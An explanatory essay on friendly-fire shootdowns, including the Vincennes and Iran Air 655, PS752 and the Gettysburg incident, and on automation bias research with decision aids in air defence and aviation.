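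The operators who might have mistrusted the screen had gone off watch, and their replacements did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025). The new operators treated a track without a friendly reply as "unknown", and the crew in the combat information centre, the room from which the ship is fought, mistook the returning jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Some of the crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had little to check that belief against. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser's crew took no part in planning the strikes, and that members of the watch did not understand when the jets would leave or how they would return. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage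 of refuelling ships had earlier cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days.

### Evidence that the jets were friendly

Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The most detailed public account of what these may have been is *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial article for Station HYPO. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same kind, wrote it months before the Navy released anything, relying on people he said knew parts of the story. By his account, one operator on the *Gettysburg* did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. Radar coverage was then reduced for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared someone labelled it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's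 computers. A woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act.

If Eyer is right about the computers, the sources that night also had a common origin. He writes that Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position reports and identifications from radar emissions all tended to get stuck in one subsystem. A crew that saw none of them would seem to have three separate reasons to doubt that the aircraft was friendly. Suppose each kind of message goes missing for one friendly aircraft in five and is always absent for a hostile one. If the failures are independent, all three will be missing for only one friendly aircraft in 125, and the combined likelihood ratio is 125. If a single software fault blocks all three, they will be missing for one friendly aircraft in five, and the ratio is only 5.

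The same fault could disable a safeguard. Eyer writes that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch, and that the weapon system will not fire at a target that returns a valid reply. This protects the target if the crew overlooks a reply on the screen, but not if the reply never reaches the part of the system that controls the launch.

Navy officials confirmed part of this account, telling TWZ that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed across the fleet, and that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. A fault common to many ships also makes it less useful to check an identification with another ship, since two crews using the same flawed software may make the same mistake.

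### The judgment on the captain

The investigators did not think any of this excused the captain. They found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". Under that standard, a commander must consider more than whether his own screen shows a threat. They wrote that he had low situational awareness and his team could not help him regain it, but that he could have understood and mitigated the faulty equipment and the crew's weak proficiency. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

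The investigators also faulted people other than the captain. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They also found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot. That is a demanding finding, because the two launches came within about a minute of each other and the first clear warnings arrived during that minute. The failure to order a ceasefire over the next five minutes is harder to defend, because a third friendly jet was on the cruiser's screens. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

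The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (subordinates speaking up against a mistake) and a lack of cohesion in the group. It mentions no equipment fault. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed, which contradicts the IFF and radar faults described in the same article. The training and equipment explanations are compatible. A well-drilled crew that knew its IFF was unreliable could have given a missing reply almost no weight and asked the carrier by voice. The faults became dangerous because the ship did not report them properly and the new watch did not know about them.

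### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

The crew that shot down flight 752 had far fewer sources to consult. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq on 8 January 2020 and was expecting retaliation. At about four that morning it raised its air-defence alert and began requiring military approval for civil departures. The crew operated a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles, which was guarding Tehran for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

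Iran's civil aviation authority attributed the disaster to the same mistake in its factual report of July 2020 and its final report of 2021. The crew moved the vehicle, by only 100 metres according to the final report, and did not realign its system with north afterwards. The July report put the resulting error at 107 degrees and the final one at 105. Because the stored alignment was outdated, the system showed every correct detection in the wrong place. Janes (2020) reports that the airliner appeared to the crew on a bearing of 52 degrees. Adding back the 107-degree error gives a bearing of 159 degrees, a little east of due south, which is roughly where Tehran's international airport lay. An airliner climbing away from the airport on its assigned route therefore looked like something approaching Tehran from a direction in which no departure was due.

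Watching for longer would not have corrected the misalignment. If a radar's random error has a standard deviation of σ and its alignment is off by a fixed angle b, the typical error of the average of n measurements is √(b² + σ²/n). With a random error of one degree, averaging a hundred measurements shrinks the random part to a tenth of a degree but leaves all 107 degrees of misalignment. The sweeps agreed with each other because they all used the same false north, so only a source outside the vehicle could have revealed the error.

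The military coordination centre had cleared the flight about four minutes before the first launch. By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target to the centre within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the centre's records don't show the message. Under the rule quoted by OPSGROUP, operators who can't reach the centre and receive no order to fire "are not authorised to fire". The operator fired anyway, at 06:14:41 Tehran time, and then fired a second missile. All 176 people on board died. The procedure had the safer default of prohibiting fire without an order, but it failed because nothing physically prevented the operator from ignoring it.

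On the *Gettysburg*, accurate evidence was available within the ship and the strike group, and investigators faulted people for not using it. The Iranian account, by contrast, describes an operator who was cut off from the evidence that would have corrected him. The Standard's *Iran agency says chain of errors caused Ukrainian plane crash* reports the further claim that he did not know his unit had moved. If all that is true, he had some excuse for misjudging the aircraft, but he still had no excuse for firing.

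Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were on the flight, does not accept the account as complete. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian forensic team objects that a misalignment of 105 degrees should have been obvious to the unit's immediate commanders. Missile units normally work inside a larger air-defence network, and Iranian units had to consult their command to tell airliners from attackers and to get permission to fire. The team infers that the unit very likely discussed earlier departures from the same airport with its command. Each of those aircraft would have appeared about 105 degrees from its true direction, so the error should have been noticed before flight 752 took off.

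That inference depends on when the unit was watching. Iran's final report places the move at 04:54 and says the system then stayed on standby until 06:07, five minutes before the airliner departed, which would have left little time to notice anything odd about other traffic. The Canadian team could not confirm how the misalignment arose. Its stronger point, in the chapter *Command and Control Failures*, is that the military coordination centre had civilian radar data and flight details for flight 752, and that Iran has not shown whether any of this reached the missile unit or its immediate command, though it must have that information. If the data did reach them, the crew or its superiors had contradictory data and relied on the wrong part. Otherwise, the failure lay with whoever put a missile unit on high alert beside an international airport without usable information about civil traffic.

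Ukrainian criticism of the July report was more about Iran's credibility than the radar's alignment. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* quotes a senior Ukrainian official, speaking anonymously, who called the Iranian explanation "not particularly credible" because Iran had changed its story too often. This is a reason to demand the underlying records, but it doesn't show that the misalignment never happened. Canada objects more specifically that Iran names the operator's actions as the primary cause and leaves out the commanders who should have been overseeing him.

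## Time pressure and expectation

A crew that distrusts its data can check again, but each check takes time while the aircraft approaches. Deciding sooner means deciding on less evidence, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off.

### Three looks or seven

Suppose a crew starts from odds of 1 to 100 that an approaching aircraft is about to attack. At each look an operator checks one more thing about it, such as its height or its response to a warning. A look gives the right answer three times in four, so one that points to an attack has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25, or 3. If the looks are independent and all point to an attack, the odds after n looks are:

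odds = 1/100 × 3ⁿ

| Looks | Odds | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 5 | 2.43 | 71% |
| 6 | 7.29 | 88% |
| 7 | 21.87 | 96% |

The crew needs seven looks to reach 90% confidence, because six fall just short. At one look every half-minute, seven looks take three and a half minutes. A crew that must decide after a minute and a half has had three looks and is 21% sure.

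Firing may still be right. If missing a threat is ten times as bad as a false engagement, firing is justified once the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 9%, which it does after the third look. Nearly four in five of the aircraft that crews shoot down at that point will have been harmless.

The chance of three wrong looks in a row at a harmless aircraft is one in 64, but many aircraft flew over the Persian Gulf in 1988. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic centre in one week that July, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the admiral who led the inquiry. If each had flown past a ship that fired after three hostile looks in a row, the ship would have fired on about 28 of them that week. If the ship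 had required seven, it would have fired on about one every nine weeks.

An expectation can reduce the number of looks a crew needs. To reach 90%, a crew that starts from odds of 1 to 1,000 needs nine looks, one that starts from 1 to 10 needs five, and one that starts from even odds needs two. This reasoning is sound if the crew has a good basis for its expectation and each look adds new information. An aircraft flying steadily towards a ship will be on the same course half a minute later whoever is aboard, so checking the course again adds almost nothing.

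### The deadline operators believe in

The deadline for a shot is the last moment at which it would still stop the attack. It depends on the attacker's speed, the range of its weapon and the time the ship's missile needs to reach the attacker. Crews can measure the speed, but they have to infer the weapon from what they believe the aircraft to be. A mistaken identification can therefore leave them less time to correct it. An F-14 fighter with Maverick missiles could fire from 13 nautical miles (24 kilometres). An airliner has no weapon, so a crew that recognised the aircraft as an airliner would have no deadline.

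On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* waited past his own deadline to fire on an approaching aircraft. His ship had told the regional commander that it would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When the aircraft came within that range, Rogers held fire because nobody had detected a fighter's radar emissions. He gave the order to fire when the aircraft was between 11 and 12 miles away.

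If the aircraft had been an F-14 with Maverick missiles, the captain would already have waited too long. If it had carried only bombs, he could have waited longer, though his own missiles were less likely to hit a target within ten miles. He delayed for more than a minute, which counts in his favour, but the officer advising him on air defence did not use that time to check the aircraft's altitude.

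### What the *Stark* taught the fleet

The opposite expectation had misled the crew of the frigate *Stark*. Iraqi jets regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and American crews were used to seeing them pass. On 17 May 1987 the crew knew that an Iraqi jet was approaching well before it fired, but treated it as another routine flight until it was too late to defend the ship.

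American commanders then clarified the rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. Standing orders for the Gulf stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Another order required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The Fogarty report lists the *Stark* among the reasons Rogers fired.

He also had more recent reasons. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a battle with American ships.

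Recent experience also seemed to support that expectation. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. Those figures are a poor guide to the traffic as a whole, because crews challenge aircraft that already look suspicious. Identifying an aircraft as an F-14 also did not establish that it was attacking. Ships had challenged seven F-14s in the preceding weeks, but the Iranian air force's last confirmed attack on shipping was in February.

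### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

Aegis recorded the airliner's position, height and transponder replies throughout its flight. The inquiry matched these recordings with testimony to produce a timeline.

| Time (Zulu) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Flight 655 leaves Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | Its track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
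| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | The *Vincennes* makes its first radio challenge |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | An operator reports a military transponder code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship announces that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 | Rogers holds fire |
| Late 06:53 | 14 | 12,000 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | 11 to 12 | Over 12,000 | Rogers turns the firing key |
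| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its two main guns jammed, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. Rogers kept his attention on the boats. He first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

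One officer came close to identifying the aircraft correctly. At 06:51 he saw it rising slowly, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody followed up.

The airliner's transponder sent its assigned civil reply, Mode 3 code 6760, for the whole flight. But the operator who identified tracks reported a military reply, Mode 2 code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but for almost 90 seconds the area from which his equipment accepted replies stayed near Bandar Abbas instead of moving with the airliner. The reply he reported was probably real but came from another aircraft, possibly a military one on the ground there. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal unusually far.

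Other people repeated the F-14 report over the ship's voice circuits. Several believed it had come from the signals-intelligence room, which would have been a second source. The operator there denied sending it, but the inquiry thought he probably had. General George Crist, the regional commander, stressed in his review that the identification operator's report had been enough by itself to get the aircraft labeled an F-14.

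The aircraft's silence also seemed to confirm the threat. The ship called it on the military and international distress frequencies. The fleet's briefing for arriving ships warned that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, and the inquiry concluded that the pilot, busy climbing and talking to two control centres, was probably not listening to the international one. Some calls were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", which no airline pilot would take to mean him. An airliner was therefore almost as likely as an attacker to stay silent, so the silence was weak evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

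### A climb reported as a descent

Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track information to the ship's leaders, began reporting that it was descending. The tapes show it climbing until the missiles struck. The inquiry put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator, though it is unclear whether they had independently concluded that the aircraft was descending.

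A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfilment", or reading data to fit an expected event, in this case an attack. The coordinator was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, and they thought he unconsciously distorted what he saw to match that belief.

Scenario fulfilment is different from giving weight to a warning. Suppose a crew starts with odds of 1 to 10 that an aircraft is attacking, then makes two observations that suggest it is harmless. Each should divide the odds by 3, leaving 1 to 90, or about 1%. If the crew misreads both as signs of an attack, each triples the odds instead, giving 9 to 10, or 47%. The crew has then counted its expectation twice, first in the starting odds and again in how it read the evidence.

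The inquiry also considered a simpler mistake. As the aircraft approached, its distance fell while its height rose. The coordinator may have confused the two numbers on his display, or read out distances that his listeners took for heights.

Another possibility is confusion over a track number. The *Vincennes* first called the airliner 4474, but the frigate *Sides* reported it over the data link as 4131, and the *Vincennes*'s system merged the two tracks under the second number. Three minutes later a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to the reconstruction in Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's June 1992 thesis, republished by The Black Vault, someone asked about 4474 and received information about the strike aircraft, which was coming in to land on an aircraft carrier.

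The inquiry's data give this idea some support. The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots when an operator on the *Vincennes* called up its track, 4474, for five seconds. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots, but two crew members remembered 445 and 450, and the ship's message afterwards gave 445. However, track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, around the time Rogers began hearing of a descent, so it cannot easily explain the later reports.

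The inquiry ruled out a "track crossover" because no two tracks had shared the number 4131, but the reuse of 4474 could still have caused confusion. No one can settle this from the tapes, because the system did not record what Rogers and the officers beside him called up on their displays.

Their memories are not a reliable substitute. One recollection was of an aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away. The inquiry traced it to half a minute after the missiles had hit, when the wreck was falling. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later compared his account with the findings, which contradicted both claims.

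Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe doubted it had settled the decision. Crowe also thought the F-14 label mattered little, because Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified, possibly hostile aircraft the same way. In Crowe's view, Rogers could not discount an aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading straight for him and did not answer, especially during a gun battle.

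But apart from the gun battle, most of that description would fit an ordinary flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai that happened to pass over the ship. If Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired even without the crew's misreadings, saving the airliner would have required a stricter threshold for firing or keeping civil flights away from the battle.

### The view from the *Sides*

The *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. He gave these reasons: the aircraft's path would not bring it close to his ship, it was emitting no fighter radar signals, F-14s had limited ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He could therefore dismiss the threat without proving that the aircraft was an airliner.

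Two others aboard read a civil transponder code and concluded that the aircraft was a regular airline flight. They remembered telling the officer in charge of tactical decisions, but he did not remember hearing it. The timeline contains no message giving their conclusion to the *Vincennes*.

The comparison shows that a crew could read the aircraft's height and code correctly at the time, but it is weaker evidence that Rogers should have reached the same decision. The aircraft was flying towards his ship and past the *Sides*, and only his crew was in a gun battle. He had also received intelligence warnings that Iran was adapting aircraft to attack ships.

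### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

According to *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy*, a page on the website of MiGFlug, a company that sells fighter-jet flights, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as commercial and the crew ignored the identification. An article in Lawfare claims nearly the opposite, that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that automation bias was a primary cause of the shootdown.

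The Fogarty report supports neither version. Aegis measured the climb and recorded the civil reply correctly, but it did not identify the aircraft as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify an aircraft's type. A Mode 3 reply could not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can send one too.

One operator entered "unknown assumed enemy", as the standing order required, and another attached the F-14 tag on the large display. The *Lawfare* article adds that the crew disregarded the airliner's size, about twice that of a fighter, but the ship's radar operators could not tell how large a contact was. The crew may have trusted the F-14 tag too much once it was on the screen, but the tag was a colleague's entry, not the machine's output.

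The inquiry found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the Aegis system. This finding does not establish whether Aegis would have fired in automatic mode.

### Stress and display design

Before the findings were published, press reports, including Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, described overwrought sailors misreading a system that worked. The findings also gave stress a large role. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Machine Failing* that the explanation should start earlier, and he traces the failure to decisions made years before the ship sailed. Software can meet its specification and still be badly suited to the people who use it.

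His main example is the missing height indicator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the 1970s he pushed for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but his managers rejected it. Operators instead had to remember successive heights and compare them in their heads, on paper or with a calculator.

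Ding attributes such choices to "waterfall" development, in which engineers fix the requirements first and users test the product near the end. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. Later testing was also unrealistic because crews could often work out when a simulated attack was coming and from which direction. The General Accounting Office had gathered its evidence on the testing before the shootdown, so its criticism is less prone to hindsight than later accounts are.

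The official findings contain further evidence for Ding. The large screens could not show height, so officers had to look at a small readout more than once. One of those screens showed a 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line, and Rogers counted the airliner's distance of three or four miles from the centre as evidence against it. The officer who had to authorise the missiles pressed the wrong button five times while his console kept prompting him to select a weapon.

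Even so, the missing indicator cannot fully explain the reports of a descent. The numbers on the readout were rising, and several people on the *Vincennes* read them correctly. A better display would have made the false report easier to catch, but stress or expectation may still have produced it. The investigators recommended changes to the displays and a study of stress. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, announced display changes and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and that nobody would face discipline.

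The organisation of the watch also made mistakes harder to catch. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving an inexperienced officer in the post that normally checked the air picture. The trusted officer also had to report both battles to the regional commander by radio. He could have checked the aircraft's height on the console in front of him, but he relied on the petty officers. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry.

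### When fast recognition works

Relying on familiar people and patterns is often sensible when time is short. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. A commander recognised a fire as a familiar type and thought of an action that usually worked. He then imagined carrying it out and gave the order unless he saw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

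In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Confidence alone is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when they have learned the wrong pattern.

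Klein's best-known military example involves the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester*. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, its air-defence officer, Michael Riley, saw a radar contact heading from the Kuwaiti coast towards the allied fleet. American A-6 attack jets had been returning by a similar route, and the contact resembled them in speed and radar size. Riley quickly felt it was a missile but couldn't say why. A second radar then showed it flying lower than the jets usually did, and he fired. The contact was an Iraqi Silkworm missile, and the *Gloucester* destroyed it.

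Klein later suggested that because the missile flew low, it emerged from the radar clutter near the coast later, and so farther out to sea, than a jet would have. This could have made it seem to accelerate. This is a reconstruction, and Riley did not describe that cue at the time. But he had watched many jets fly the route, so he had a good basis to notice that this contact was different. He also got a height reading before firing, which could have proved him wrong.

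The crew of the *Vincennes* had far less chance to learn the difference between an airliner and an attacker. The ship had been in the region for about six weeks and had never been in combat. In a large exercise before the ship arrived, the crew had picked out attacking aircraft amid other traffic. But the crew had relied mainly on encrypted IFF replies, which neither an airliner nor an Iranian fighter can send. The inquiry recommended that some target drones in future exercises fly like airliners and use civil transponder codes.

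The *Gloucester* engagement is a single success, and people remember it partly because Riley was right. If the contact had been an A-6 flying unusually low, investigators might have accused him of scenario fulfilment. A fair test of fast recognition would also count the similar contacts that crews let pass.

### Three jets over Kuwait

Investigators would need the same kind of record to judge the loss of the three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 1 March 2026. According to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), neither government had explained by 5 March how it happened. The claims about who fired are based on very different sources.

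| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Kuwaiti forces shot down the three jets by mistake | Official statements |
| A Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot fired | Unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal* |
| A Kuwaiti Patriot battery fired | An unsourced "general consensus" in New Lines Magazine |

Scenario fulfilment is a plausible explanation, given the deadly Iranian drone strike shortly before, but there is no public evidence for it. Nobody has said how long the shooter had to decide, what the F-15Es looked like on the display or whether anyone sent them an IFF query. *New Lines* presents the incident as a warning about AI but offers no evidence that an AI system was involved.

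The loss of all three jets suggests a shared cause. If each had a 2% chance of failing to answer an IFF query, and the failures were independent, all three would fail only eight times in a million. An outdated code loaded into all of them, a fault in the shooter's receiver or a failure to send the query is much more likely.

The two press accounts also imply different amounts of time to decide. A fighter pilot may have been able to fly closer and look, whereas a Patriot crew that mistook the jets for incoming missiles might have believed it had only seconds.

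## Automation bias and the rejection of correct advice

Officers on the *Vincennes* trusted a colleague's label that marked an airliner as a fighter. When software supplies the label, operators can err by accepting wrong advice or by rejecting correct advice. In the 1990s psychologists began testing how readily students and pilots accept wrong advice from a machine. Political scientists have since run similar tests with the general public and with future army officers.

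### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and to commission errors, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, illustrate omission errors with a fatal 2016 car crash. A Tesla driver was watching a film when the car's Autopilot software failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. He had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, but nothing warned him of the trailer.

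Complacency means watching an automated system less closely than its failure rate warrants. It can go on for a long time without causing harm. Shortly before that crash, Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote that he had driven past his exits under Autopilot because he was busy with emails and calls. Automation bias can also occur without complacency, when someone looks at the contrary evidence and discounts it, and in that case a reminder to look would not help.

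Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. Relying on an aid too much or too little can cause either of the two mistakes in air defence, depending on what the aid recommended.

| What the operator does | If the aid calls the aircraft hostile | If the aid calls the aircraft friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Follows wrong advice | False engagement | Missed threat |
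| Rejects correct advice | Missed threat | False engagement |

A crew that distrusts its equipment is not necessarily less likely to shoot down an airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but Aegis had not identified the airliner as civilian, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

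Suppose an operator identifies 75% of aircraft correctly and an aid identifies 90%. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that half the aircraft are hostile. In 100 cases, they will disagree about 30 times. The aid will be right in 22 or 23 of those cases and the operator in seven or eight.

If an operator is right 75% of the time, an aid is right 90% of the time, and the operator has no other way to check, the operator should follow the aid whenever the two disagree. This raises the operator's accuracy to 90%, but in seven or eight cases out of a hundred it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A researcher who looked only at those cases would see commission errors, even though the operator could not have done better with the same information.

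Following the aid is a mistake when the operator has better evidence, such as a gauge that never fails, and enough time to check it. It can also be a mistake when the aid's average accuracy is a poor guide to a particular call. For instance, when hostile aircraft are rare, most "hostile" calls can be wrong even if the aid is 90% accurate overall.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests a cause that investigators may not have established. Organisations tend to respond to a finding of over-reliance with training or new procedures, which do not address every reason people make errors with computer support.

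### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people doing cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) called it the first such direct comparison. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press the correct button. Students faced 100 such events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. Half the students also had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers programmed it to miss six events and to give a wrong instruction on six other occasions. They told the students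 that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

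These rates cover only the occasions when the aid failed. Over the whole experiment, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it. In the table, the figures for the 12 failures are the total minus the first row.

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
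| 12 on which it failed | 5.6 | 11.8 | −6.2 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

With the aid, students gave about 0.13 more correct responses for each event it handled properly and about 0.52 fewer for each event it failed on. If they had behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. That figure is rough, since people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often. It also counts every event equally, whereas in air defence a single wrong instruction could do far more harm than a correct one prevents.

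On average, the students estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain why they followed it. A better predictor of their errors was the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, which had a correlation of 0.66 with following wrong instructions. But the students reported this feeling after the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than what had caused it.

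The aid also did not free the students' attention for other work. Those who had it tracked the moving target no better than those without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

### Pilots and second crew members

Experienced pilots made a similar error to the students, who had only a few minutes' practice and might have been unusually easy to mislead. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

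So they had made a mistake by their own standard. In a separate study, other researchers found that 25% of pilots using paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft.

Skitka tested whether adding a second person guards against automation bias. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The second member of each pair shared the duty of watching the gauges and the map, but also had to complete a sheet of multiplication problems that represented a co-pilot's other work.

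The pairs did no better on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Teaching students about automation bias in advance reduced the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 of six, but not the events they missed.

One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. In earlier vigilance tasks, people working in groups had missed more than people working alone. A second person might still help, because an experiment the size of Skitka's could miss a modest benefit and the co-pilots were busy. But reviewers who also wait for the machine to raise an alarm add little independent evidence, however many of them there are.

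### Why a better aid's mistakes are harder to catch

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who had seen the aid perform badly had a reason to keep checking it.

As an aid improves, an operator's disagreement with it also becomes weaker evidence that the aid is wrong. The table illustrates this for 10,000 aircraft and the operator who is right 75% of the time, still assuming that the aid's mistakes are independent of the operator's.

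| Aid's accuracy | Cases in which operator and aid disagree | Disagreements in which the aid is wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3,750 | 1,875 | 50% |
| 90% | 3,000 | 750 | 25% |
| 99% | 2,550 | 75 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 2,505 | 7 or 8 | 0.3% |

When the aid is 99% accurate, an operator who investigates every disagreement must look into 34 of them to find one mistake by the aid. In the other 33, the operator will turn out to be wrong, and so learns to stop investigating. In another 25 cases the operator makes the same mistake as the aid, so there is no disagreement to investigate.

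Operators also get less practice at recognising failures as an aid becomes more accurate. Someone who handles 20 recommendations a day will see about two wrong ones a day if the aid is 90% accurate, but only one every 50 days if it is 99.9% accurate. The mistakes may also look more convincing. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious breakdowns.

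Other things being equal, the more accurate aid is still safer. In 1,000 recommendations, an aid that is 90% accurate makes 100 mistakes. If operators catch 35 of them, roughly the proportion of wrong instructions that Skitka's students resisted, 65 get through. An aid that is 99% accurate lets through at most ten, even if nobody checks its recommendations. It would cause more harm only if a force used it for more than six times as many decisions, or if its mistakes were much more serious.

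### Aircraft identification in nine countries

The students in Skitka's study monitored instruments. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults on a task closer to combat identification, in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

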